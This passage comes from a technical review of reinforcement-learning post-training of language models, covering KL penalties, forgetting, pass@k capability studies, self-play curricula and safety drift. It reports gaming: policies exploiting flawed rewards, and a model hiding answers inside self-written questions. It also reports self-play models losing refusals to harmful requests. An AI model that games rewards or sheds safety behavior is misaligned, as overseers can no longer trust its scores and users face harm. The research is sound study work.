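Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before 8% of purchases. A KL limit of 0.02 from a fixed reference allows that share to rise to about 14%. If the reference is updated each phase, ten phases under the same limit can raise it to about 92%.

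KL divergence can also grow faster than the number of phases. For example, if a policy chooses a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, shifting the curve by $d$ produces a KL divergence of $d^2/2$, so a limit of 0.02 per phase allows a shift of 0.2. Ten such shifts in the same direction move the curve by 2 and produce a divergence from the original of 2.0, which is 100 times that of one phase. Ten shifts in unrelated directions would produce only 10 times the divergence of one, and shifts that alternate back and forth would return the policy to where it began.

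These calculations show how much change a per-phase limit permits, but a real curriculum might not keep moving in one direction or use the whole allowance each time.

Most methods use a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ instead of a hard limit, but moving the reference has a similar effect. For a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy under the penalized objective has odds of success $e^{1/\beta}$ times those of the reference. If that policy becomes the next reference and training continues on the same task, the odds rise by the same factor. After $n$ phases, the odds have risen by a factor of $e^{n/\beta}$, the same as after one phase with a penalty of $\beta/n$. With $\beta = 1$, one phase raises a one-in-a-million pass rate to 2.7 in a million, ten phases raise it to 2.2%, and twenty raise it to 99.8%.

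But the agent can approach these optimal policies only if it sees some successes. With a fixed reference and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the same formula gives an optimal pass rate above 99.99% for the one-in-a-million task. This is a rough guide because GRPO also rescales the rewards. At common penalty strengths, the lack of successes is a bigger obstacle to learning such a task than the penalty.

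### Fixed, reset, moving and missing references

| Reference policy | What the KL penalty restrains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Total change from the starting model | Basic GRPO |
| Reset from time to time | Change since the last reset | ProRL |
| Moved at every phase | Change within the phase | *WebRL* |
| None | Nothing, though clipping still restrains each update | *DAPO* |

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference model comes to dominate the objective. To train for longer, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It also clears the optimizer's state, the running averages that determine the size of each weight change.

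NVIDIA used the same technique in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training consisted of eight consecutive runs, with a $\beta$ of only 0.0001. Validation scores fell toward the end of the first run, and continuing that run caused a sharp drop in competitive programming scores. After a reset, the second run used the same settings, and the scores began to rise again. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as more rollouts per task or a penalty for answers that never ended.

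It is therefore hard to say how much the new reference contributed. Even between the first two runs, the optimizer's state was also cleared, which could account for some of the recovery because the penalty was so small. The final model's average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 percentage points, but some of this gain came from learning to put answers in the required tags.

*ARMOR* (2026), which stabilizes training with samples from an anchor policy, provides a closer comparison. Resetting the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that resets also helped in summarization experiments. They argue that a policy often exploits a flawed reward at a sharp peak, where small changes to the policy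 have a large effect on the reward. In their experiments, resets led the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. So moving the reference can sometimes improve the direction of training as well as allow more training.

*What Broke & Why* gives the opposite advice for runs in which the training reward and the divergence from the reference both rise while held-out scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the original reference, using a $\beta$ of at least 0.001 (ten times NVIDIA's value), and stopping earlier if necessary. The disagreement is partly about whether the reference should preserve what the base model could do, which favors keeping it fixed, or allow as much improvement as possible on the training tasks, which favors resetting it.

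Some projects use no penalty. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the clipping rule still keeps the divergence small in each update if the update itself is small. Clipping compares the policy with the one that produced the latest rollouts, so, like a moving reference, it limits the change in each update but not the total change over many updates.

### Why training on its own attempts keeps a policy close

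Reinforcement learning often changes a model less than these weak limits allow. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When both methods had improved the new skill equally, the models trained with GRPO had lost almost none of their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost a good deal.

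How much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved it from the base model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. A curve based on that divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small network that sorted images of digits into odd and even.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives to find out why GRPO moved the model less. A simpler version of GRPO that reinforced only the policy's correct attempts preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Training on correct and incorrect answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as plain imitation. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the policy's own outputs, which can only strengthen behavior the policy already shows.

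The paper also contains a useful formula. Of all the policies that always succeed at a task, the one closest to the original is the original with its failures removed. If the original pass rate is $p$, its divergence from the original is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = -\log p$$

The smallest change that makes a model always succeed at a task, measured as KL divergence from the original model, is the negative natural log of its original pass rate. This is 2.3 at a pass rate of 10% and 13.8 at one in a million. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a simple form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes a mathematical property that families of neural network policies generally lack, so it explains why training tends toward that policy but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

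Even the closest policy that solves a task is far away if the task requires a large change. In the example with six sub-skills, perfecting them one at a time takes six moves of 2.3, for a total of 13.8. An ideal learner would end at the same policy whether it learned the sub-skills one by one or the whole task at once. In that case, the curriculum affects only whether the agent can reach that policy.

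That result relies on each task including all the earlier ones, which a proposer that invents new tasks every round does not guarantee. Even if each round ends near the policy it started from, another policy that can do the final tasks may be closer to the base model than the one training reaches. *RL's Razor* tested training on one new task at a time, so its results don't show how far a long sequence of tasks would move a model. According to the paper, the link between KL divergence and forgetting also remains untested at the largest scales.

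### Counting the weights that changed

Another way to measure distance is to compare the stored weights before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model than most in this literature, the share was 86% after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

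These figures partly reflect how computers store the weights, so they may understate how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Most projects use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. At a typical learning rate, a weight of 0.02 might need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed equally well and no weights remained unchanged.

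Rounding may not fully explain why so many weights appear unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can build up until they become visible. Using a test suited to bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged, with the lowest shares after long training. Among models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint, the share was 45.5% to 53.8% in three models specialized in mathematics or code, but 38.4% and 36.3% in two versions of ProRL. The ProRL models also trained on more varied tasks, so longer training may not be the only reason more of their weights changed.

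Separate training runs tend to change the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between pairs of runs was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the changes in two separately trained models were almost at right angles when compared layer by layer. Two runs can therefore change many of the same weights in quite different ways. Comparing successive phases of a single curriculum in the same way would show whether their changes build on each other, as with the ten equal shifts, or mostly point in unrelated directions.

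The size of the weight changes is also a poor guide to what a model has lost. In the digit experiments, three measures of that size explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. Changing a few important weights can matter more than changing many unimportant ones.

### What a small KL divergence can hide

KL divergence measures behavior directly, but it is easy to misread, partly because a small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which trained models on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, reports average divergences from the reference of 0.022, 0.057, 0.083 and 0.082 per token at four successive checkpoints, and describes this as mild drift. But at 0.082 per token, the total reaches 2 after about 24 tokens, and beyond that point Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much behavior can change. Similarly,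 the divergence of 13.8 that turns a one-in-a-million success into a certainty averages only 0.014 per token over a rollout of 1,000 tokens.

The measured drift also depends on the tasks and text used to measure it. The figures from *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cover only information-extraction tasks, and the paper warns that drift on other tasks may be larger. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) found that divergence in the model's responses stayed nearly flat, while divergence in the probabilities it assigned to the text of the questions kept rising during the same training. That experiment used a fixed set of questions. When a model writes its own tasks, a similar shift could also change what it practices next, and a penalty on the solver's answers would not necessarily prevent it.

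Training choices unrelated to the tasks also affect how far a model moves from its starting policy. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon, two algorithms for turning gradients into weight changes. Muon moved two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, further from their starting policies, but AdamW moved a 1.2-billion-parameter model further when both used the same learning rate. A larger distance therefore does not prove that the curriculum taught the model more.

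The average divergence can be small even when an agent's behavior on rare requests changes almost completely. Suppose that one request in 1,000 gives an agent the chance to delete a customer's records, and that training raises the probability that it does so from 0.1% to 99.9%. If the agent behaves exactly as before on every other request, the average divergence is about 0.007, well within the limit of 0.02 for a single phase. A harmless change can produce a far larger divergence. If the share of replies that the agent begins with "Certainly" rises from 1% to 99%, the divergence is about 4.5.

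KL divergence also depends on which policy comes first. The usual penalty averages over what the current policy does, while the measure that best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor* averages over what the base model did. If the base model asked for confirmation before 5% of purchases and the current policy never asks, the divergence used in the usual penalty is only about 0.05, because the current policy always does what the base model did 95% of the time. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite, because the base model sometimes asked and the current policy never does.

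## Do agents trained this way solve problems that the base model could not?

A trained agent that succeeds more often may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only be more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. The difference matters because a curriculum is meant to lead an agent to tasks that the base model would almost never complete, as in the illustration with six sub-skills. To test whether real training does this, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it catches up with the trained agent.

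### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts therefore has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and putting the measured success rate into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an estimate without this bias. If $n$ attempts include $c$ successes,

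$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ without replacement are all failures. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 78%, while the simpler formula gives 67%. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did, so it is very noisy for tasks the model rarely solves.

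The table shows three invented models on a test with three problems. The first three columns give each model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 0.0001% | 7% | 67% |
| Trained model X | 90% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 30% | 37% |
| Trained model Y | 90% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 100% |

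X and Y look almost the same after one attempt. With 1,000 attempts, X falls behind the base model because it has nearly stopped solving problem B. On a graph of pass@k against $k$, X's curve starts above the base model's and then drops below it, which suggests that X is more reliable but has no new abilities. Y's curve stays above the base model's because Y can solve problem C. But given a million attempts, the base model would have a 63% chance of solving problem C too, so Y's advantage depends on how many attempts are allowed.

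### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models solved more when given many. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on, and the trained models' solutions could already be sampled from the base models. On this view, training sharpens the model by concentrating probability on good answers it already gives. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly, while distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

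*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, because average scores can hide which problems a model gained and lost. One trained model was the second version of ProRL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers periodically reset its reference policy. Each model had up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and between 1,024 and 16,384 at each of the others. The base model and ProRL both solved the same 2,388 questions at least once. ProRL also solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the base model did solve.

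Larger models had smaller losses. After training, one 14-billion-parameter model solved 16 questions that its base model had not, but failed 23 that the base model had solved. Total losses still exceeded total gains for every model that Wu and colleagues tested.

On the puzzles, ProRL's lead over the base model depended on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per question. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. The lead did not disappear on every puzzle; on another graph-coloring task, for example, the first version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

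Very large values of $k$ can also make a base model look better than it is. On AIME 2024, the base model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first version of ProRL. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one, and a model that gives widely varied answers can score well without sound reasoning. Guessing a program that passes a set of tests is much harder, so crossing curves on coding problems are better evidence.

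Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or *DAPO*. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while *DAPO* reduced it on four. On one benchmark, the *DAPO* model scored higher after one attempt (41% to 36%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher after 256 (67% to 55%). This is consistent with the finding that distillation can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

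### Self-play compared with its base model

These experiments mostly used fixed collections of problems. A self-play system writes new ones as it learns, which might help it solve problems the base model could not. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this with Absolute Zero's self-written programming puzzles, using the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

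The self-play models had higher pass@k than their base models at small $k$ on two coding benchmarks and AIME. At large $k$, the base models scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves the range of problems the base model can solve better than standard reinforcement learning does, perhaps because the changing puzzles keep the model's answers varied. Their pass@k curves don't include a model trained with standard reinforcement learning, so this comparison relies on earlier studies. The nonsignificant difference at large $k$ is also weak evidence that self-play preserved this range, especially on a test as small as AIME.

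The proposer wrote harder puzzles as training went on. Chae and colleagues collected 800 puzzles from different stages of training, in which the task was to work out a program's output, and had the 7-billion-parameter base and self-play models each answer every puzzle eight times. Later puzzles had lower solve rates and longer answers, and the self-play model's answer length varied more with difficulty than the base model's did. Still, the harder puzzles did not clearly extend the range of benchmark problems that the model could solve.

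One possible reason is that the models' outputs became less varied. Policy entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, fell during training in both model sizes. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so further attempts add little. Entropy was higher when the model was proposing puzzles than when it was solving them. It also stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter run without updates to the proposer, probably because only one role was then updating the shared weights.

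Self-play left 45.7% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged. Compared with published models built on the same base, it changed more weights than standard reinforcement learning and fewer than supervised fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues attribute this to the model both writing and solving the problems. The same rounding problem that affects other counts of unchanged weights applies here, and the published models also differ in their data and length of training.

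Chae and colleagues also replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with one much like R-Zero's, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, the pass rate at which the solver's rewards vary most. Entropy hardly changed, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They still call the proposer the critical component for improvement, but none of these experiments establishes that, and the earlier results with an untrained proposer are evidence against it.

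### Does the base model set a hard limit?

Chae and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect no new abilities, which they take from an earlier version of the work by Wu and colleagues. When a policy learns only from its own attempts, each update multiplies the probability of an answer $y$ to a task $x$ by a weight:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, w_t(y, x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

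The weight $w_t$ is larger for answers that earned more reward, and $Z_t$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. If an answer starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero after any number of updates. Training can therefore shrink the policy's support, the set of answers with nonzero probability, but never enlarge it. Chae and colleagues apply this argument to the proposer and the solver separately. They conclude that if the base model assigns zero probability to every correct answer to a task, self-play will never solve that task.

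The conclusion follows, but its condition almost never holds. A language model computes next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite answer that the output rules allow has some chance, however small. Wu and colleagues make this point themselves in the latest version of their paper, which measures what a model can reach in a set number of attempts. They also softened the subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin" (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

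Chae and colleagues also apply the argument to answers that are merely very unlikely, meaning that their probability under the base model is below some small threshold. If each update can change the policy only slightly, the total probability of these answers can grow by at most a constant factor $C$ per update. They infer that this total will remain negligible.

That inference is too strong because a limit on each update, like a limit on each phase, doesn't limit the total change. If $C$ is 1.2, the bound allows a probability of one in a million to grow to 0.9% after 50 updates and to any value up to 1 after 76, though it doesn't guarantee any growth.

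In practice, sampling limits training, because training can't directly reinforce a correct answer that never appears in a rollout. A curriculum can get around this limit because all tasks share the same weights, so practicing an easier task can make success more likely on a harder one that the model has never solved. The formula describes answers to one task at a time and doesn't represent this transfer, so experiments are needed to measure how much a real curriculum produces.

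### Variations with the same answer

Regularly changing the training problems is one way to keep a model's answers varied. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) first added 36,000 rephrased problems to a set of 12,000 mathematics problems, which slowed the fall in entropy. When they replaced the rephrased problems after 300 steps, entropy began to rise and pass@32 improved.

In their main method, the model writes the variations itself:

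1. The model attempts a problem that has a known answer, and the software selects problems that it solves only some of the time.
2. The model sees one of its own correct solutions and writes new problems that should have the same answer.
3. It attempts the new problems, and the software checks its answers against the original answer key.
4. One update trains the model on the original problems, the new problems and the writing of new problems.

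For example, the question about whole numbers from 10 to 25 could become one about how many rooms are in a corridor if they are numbered 10 to 25. The answer is still 16, so it needs no vote or new answer key.

At first, the reward accepted any variation that the model could solve, and the model learned to put hints or even the answer into the question. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only variations with a moderate pass rate. A flawed variation can still pass this test if the solver sometimes reaches the original answer through a mistake.

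This method is an automatic curriculum with self-generated tasks, although they all derive from problems with human-made answer keys. For models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, it beat standard reinforcement learning by about 3 percentage points on average across 12 benchmarks. The largest model gained 18.3 points in pass@32 on AIME 2024 and 22.8 on AIME 2025 (about five and seven problems), while standard training improved these scores little. Self-generated variations can therefore help beyond the first attempt, but base models sometimes catch up only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, so 32 may be too few to establish that the base model could not solve the same problems.

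### A curriculum with help from a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) targeted problems that a model could not solve, using human-made mathematics problems and five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A stronger model then supplied worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of the ability of the model being trained. After learning to imitate these solutions, the model trained with GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to suit its current results.

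Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base versions failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. The curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base versions had solved. With ProRL, by contrast, losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

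It is hard to tell whether the curriculum or the teacher's solutions caused the gain. The solutions come from outside the model, so the support argument does not apply to them, and both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had already found that imitation could widen a model's range. The teacher supplied only a few dozen examples, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, but the curriculum's own contribution is unknown without a run that combines the same examples with reinforcement learning on randomly ordered problems.

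Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One starting model, a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. The evaluation may have cut its answers short or failed to parse them. If so, some of the improvement could come from finishing answers or formatting them correctly. The average for standard reinforcement learning also combines very different results. The training raised pass@256 by 24.4 points for one model on AIME 2025 and lowered it by 18.2 points for another on a broader mathematics test.

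### Agents that search

An agent can have more attempts at a task or more rounds of interaction within each attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, account for both with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each allows at most $T$ rounds. $T$ matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" because the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. With only one search per attempt, it can't gather both facts, however many attempts it has.

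Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to use a search tool on 200 fixed questions, one through GRPO and the other by imitating expert attempts at the same questions. Neither used an adaptive curriculum or wrote its own tasks. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 100 questions of each kind, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The mathematics problems served as a control. The models had no search tool for them, and the training data contained no mathematics.

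| Questions solved at least once | Base model | After GRPO | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO agent did slightly worse than the base model on the first attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. This reverses the pattern in which the base model catches up as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

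The result is suggestive, but the numbers are small. GRPO gained five dependent-search questions and lost one. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Imitation gained five mathematics questions without any practice in mathematics, so a net gain of four is weak evidence. And with only 64 attempts per question, a model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 64 about half the time.

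The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. The GRPO agent solved nine dependent-search questions that the imitation agent never did, while the imitation agent solved one that the GRPO agent never did. Imitation also narrowed the agent's behavior. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation agent used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after GRPO. In the mathematics experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, imitation widened the range of solvable problems. The effect of imitation may depend on the examples, since Zhai and colleagues built theirs from the annotated evidence for just 200 questions.

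### Agents that recover from mistakes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents revised programs after seeing test results, called tools, queried databases and crossed a simulated frozen lake. They trained on existing or separately generated tasks, without an adaptive curriculum or tasks they had generated themselves. The trained agents kept outperforming their base models up to 128 attempts per task. The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, two other model families and a set of computer-terminal tasks.

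The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 after GRPO, at the full turn limit and at a quarter of it.

| Task | Base, quarter limit | Trained, quarter limit | Base, full limit | Trained, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Frozen lake | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Tool calls | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
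| Database queries | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues then compared individual actions by placing the 4-billion-parameter base and trained models in the same situations. The trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of those on the frozen lake. When the researchers first introduced a mistake, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. It also went on to complete the task more often than the base model (38.5% against 22.9% in programming, and 51.3% against 38.6% on the lake). These mistakes were artificial, such as a random step away from the goal, so agents may recover differently from their own errors.

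Training therefore made the agent better at repairing mistakes but not at avoiding them. This is useful when tests reveal a bug and the agent can revise the program, but less so when an action cannot be undone. Randomly varying the turn limit during training raised pass@8 by an average of 7.5 points at the quarter limit, so the agents' weakness with few turns comes at least partly from how they were trained.

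The sampling method may also have affected the comparison. During testing, the software sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. All other tokens had zero probability, so the base model may have been unable to take some actions that it could have taken under ordinary sampling. Testing it with less restrictive settings would show whether it could close some of the gap.

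### Which studies test a curriculum?

| Study | Self-generated tasks | Adaptive curriculum | Comparison at larger $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Base model slightly ahead, but not significantly |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, from human-made problems | Yes | Gains of 18.3 and 22.8 points in pass@32 |
| Cai and colleagues | No | Yes, with a teacher | 9.8 points above the base models at pass@256 |
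| Zhai and colleagues | No | No | 81 against 77 dependent-search questions after 64 attempts |
| Zhu, Jin and colleagues | No | No | Trained agents ahead up to 128 attempts |

The two studies of multi-step agents used neither a curriculum nor self-generated tasks, and the three studies with a curriculum used single-answer problems. No study has yet tested whether an agent trained on its own multi-step tasks can solve problems that its base model could not. The Absolute Zero results are the closest available evidence on tasks that a model invents, and they don't show a new ability. The agent studies suggest that this finding might not hold for longer tasks.

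### Why longer tasks might be different

An environment supplies information that the model doesn't have. A search can return a director's name, and a failed test can show which part of a program is wrong. The base model can get the same information, so access alone doesn't explain a gap between the base model and the trained agent, but training can improve how the agent uses it. In the search experiments, both the base and GRPO agents got nearly all of their benefit from the first two rounds of searching. The base model also assigned higher probability to the wording of the GRPO agent's searches than to that agent's reasoning about the results, which suggests that training had changed the reasoning more.

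Training can also make an agent much better at long tasks just by making it more reliable at steps the base model usually gets right. This is because the probabilities of success at each step multiply. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right, or repairs it in time, 70% of the time. It completes the task about once in 44,000 attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 85%, the agent succeeds about once in 131 attempts. In 128 attempts, the base model has a 0.3% chance of at least one success and the trained agent has a 62% chance.

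Zhu, Jin and colleagues found signs that the trained agent could solve terminal tasks that the base model could not. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. Over a whole successful attempt, however, the trained policy assigned the agent's outputs a probability about $e^{228}$ times as high as the base model did. This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in ability, because it is for the exact wording of one attempt, and many other wordings would also succeed.

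Steps in written reasoning also build on one another, so agents and models that answer in one turn probably differ only in degree. Some of ProRL's advantages disappeared only at hundreds or thousands of attempts, whereas the agent studies stopped at 64 and 128. A base agent might catch up if given more attempts, although running thousands of long attempts at every task would be expensive.

### When reweighting is a new capability

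Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities, and also that it reweights strategies the base model already had. These claims can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If the base model gives every possible answer some probability, then any training, including distillation, can only change those probabilities. If distillation adds a new ability by making an unreachable solution reachable, then reinforcement learning that does the same should also count as adding one.

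Their formal definition makes this problem worse because it counts a task as within a model's ability if the model would solve it at least once given unlimited attempts. Under ordinary sampling, almost any task whose solution the model can write within the turn limit meets that condition, so training can add almost no new abilities. But the experiment measured success within 64 attempts, which training can change. In the 30-step example, the trained agent has a new ability if the limit is 128 attempts, but only greater reliability if the limit is a million.

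Pass@k also depends on having a way to identify the successful attempt. The base model could match the ProRL-trained model on the hard graph-coloring puzzle after 2,048 attempts, and a program can check a coloring almost instantly. With travel advice, a user would still have to work out which of the 2,048 replies was right.

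## Does safety behavior survive training on self-generated tasks?

Most verifiers in this literature check only the result of a task, such as a graph coloring, an output or a change to a database. They don't reward an agent for refusing a harmful request, admitting uncertainty or asking before it deletes a file. A refusal during training earns 0, like any other failure. Training might leave these safety habits intact, since the practice tasks rarely call for them, or it might weaken them by changing the weights they depend on. An agent's scores can keep rising as it loses its caution, so this loss is harder to detect than the collapse of solvers that agree on wrong answers, which lowers their accuracy.

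### Absolute Zero models before and after training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four published Absolute Zero models against the Qwen2.5 models they started from. They sent each model harmful requests, with no tricks to get around a refusal, and other language models judged the replies. HarmBench contains 400 such requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench about 21,000. RedCode-Gen, which they used only for the Coder models, contains 160 requests for malicious code. The table shows the share of safe replies before and after self-play, except in the last column, which shows the share of refusals.

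| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drop, on HEx-PHI, amounts to eight requests and could be chance, but the smallest on SALAD-Bench amounts to about 1,200.

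On RedCode-Gen, the Coder models almost stopped refusing, with the smaller one going from 50 refusals to one. This result looks the most alarming, but the column counts only clear refusals and doesn't measure how dangerous the code was. A model that replies with broken or irrelevant code scores the same as one that writes working malware.

The starting model matters too. The ordinary Qwen models here are base models, which have not had the training that usually teaches a model to refuse, and they already answered about a third of the HarmBench requests. A model with thorough safety training might lose less of its safety behavior, or it might lose more because it has more to begin with. AgentGen trained a larger, instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to imitate solutions to planning tasks in generated environments, and the model's safety score on a benchmark of 2,000 agent tasks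 also fell.

### A gradual decline over 200 steps

Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps, on Qwen2.5-7B and its Coder version, and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps. The smoothed scores fall steadily for both models, which suggests that many updates each contribute a little, rather than one bad batch of puzzles causing a sudden drop.

This is reasonable evidence that the decline accumulates, though it comes from only one run per model. With 400 requests, a single reading has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so only the trend across about twenty readings means much. One would expect this trend from Absolute Zero's update, which has no KL penalty to pull the policy back toward its starting point, but the trend doesn't show where the decline would end.

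Shao and colleagues examined the self-generated data for the 7-billion-parameter Coder model and found only ordinary, harmless coding tasks. They then fine-tuned the original model to imitate the correct solutions from self-play. This lowered its HarmBench score from 70.5% to 52.25%, while self-play lowered it only to 63.5%. So training on harmless code can weaken refusals, and the effect depends heavily on the training method. Because both models learned from the same self-generated puzzles, the comparison can't show whether it matters who wrote them.

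### Would human-written tasks do the same?

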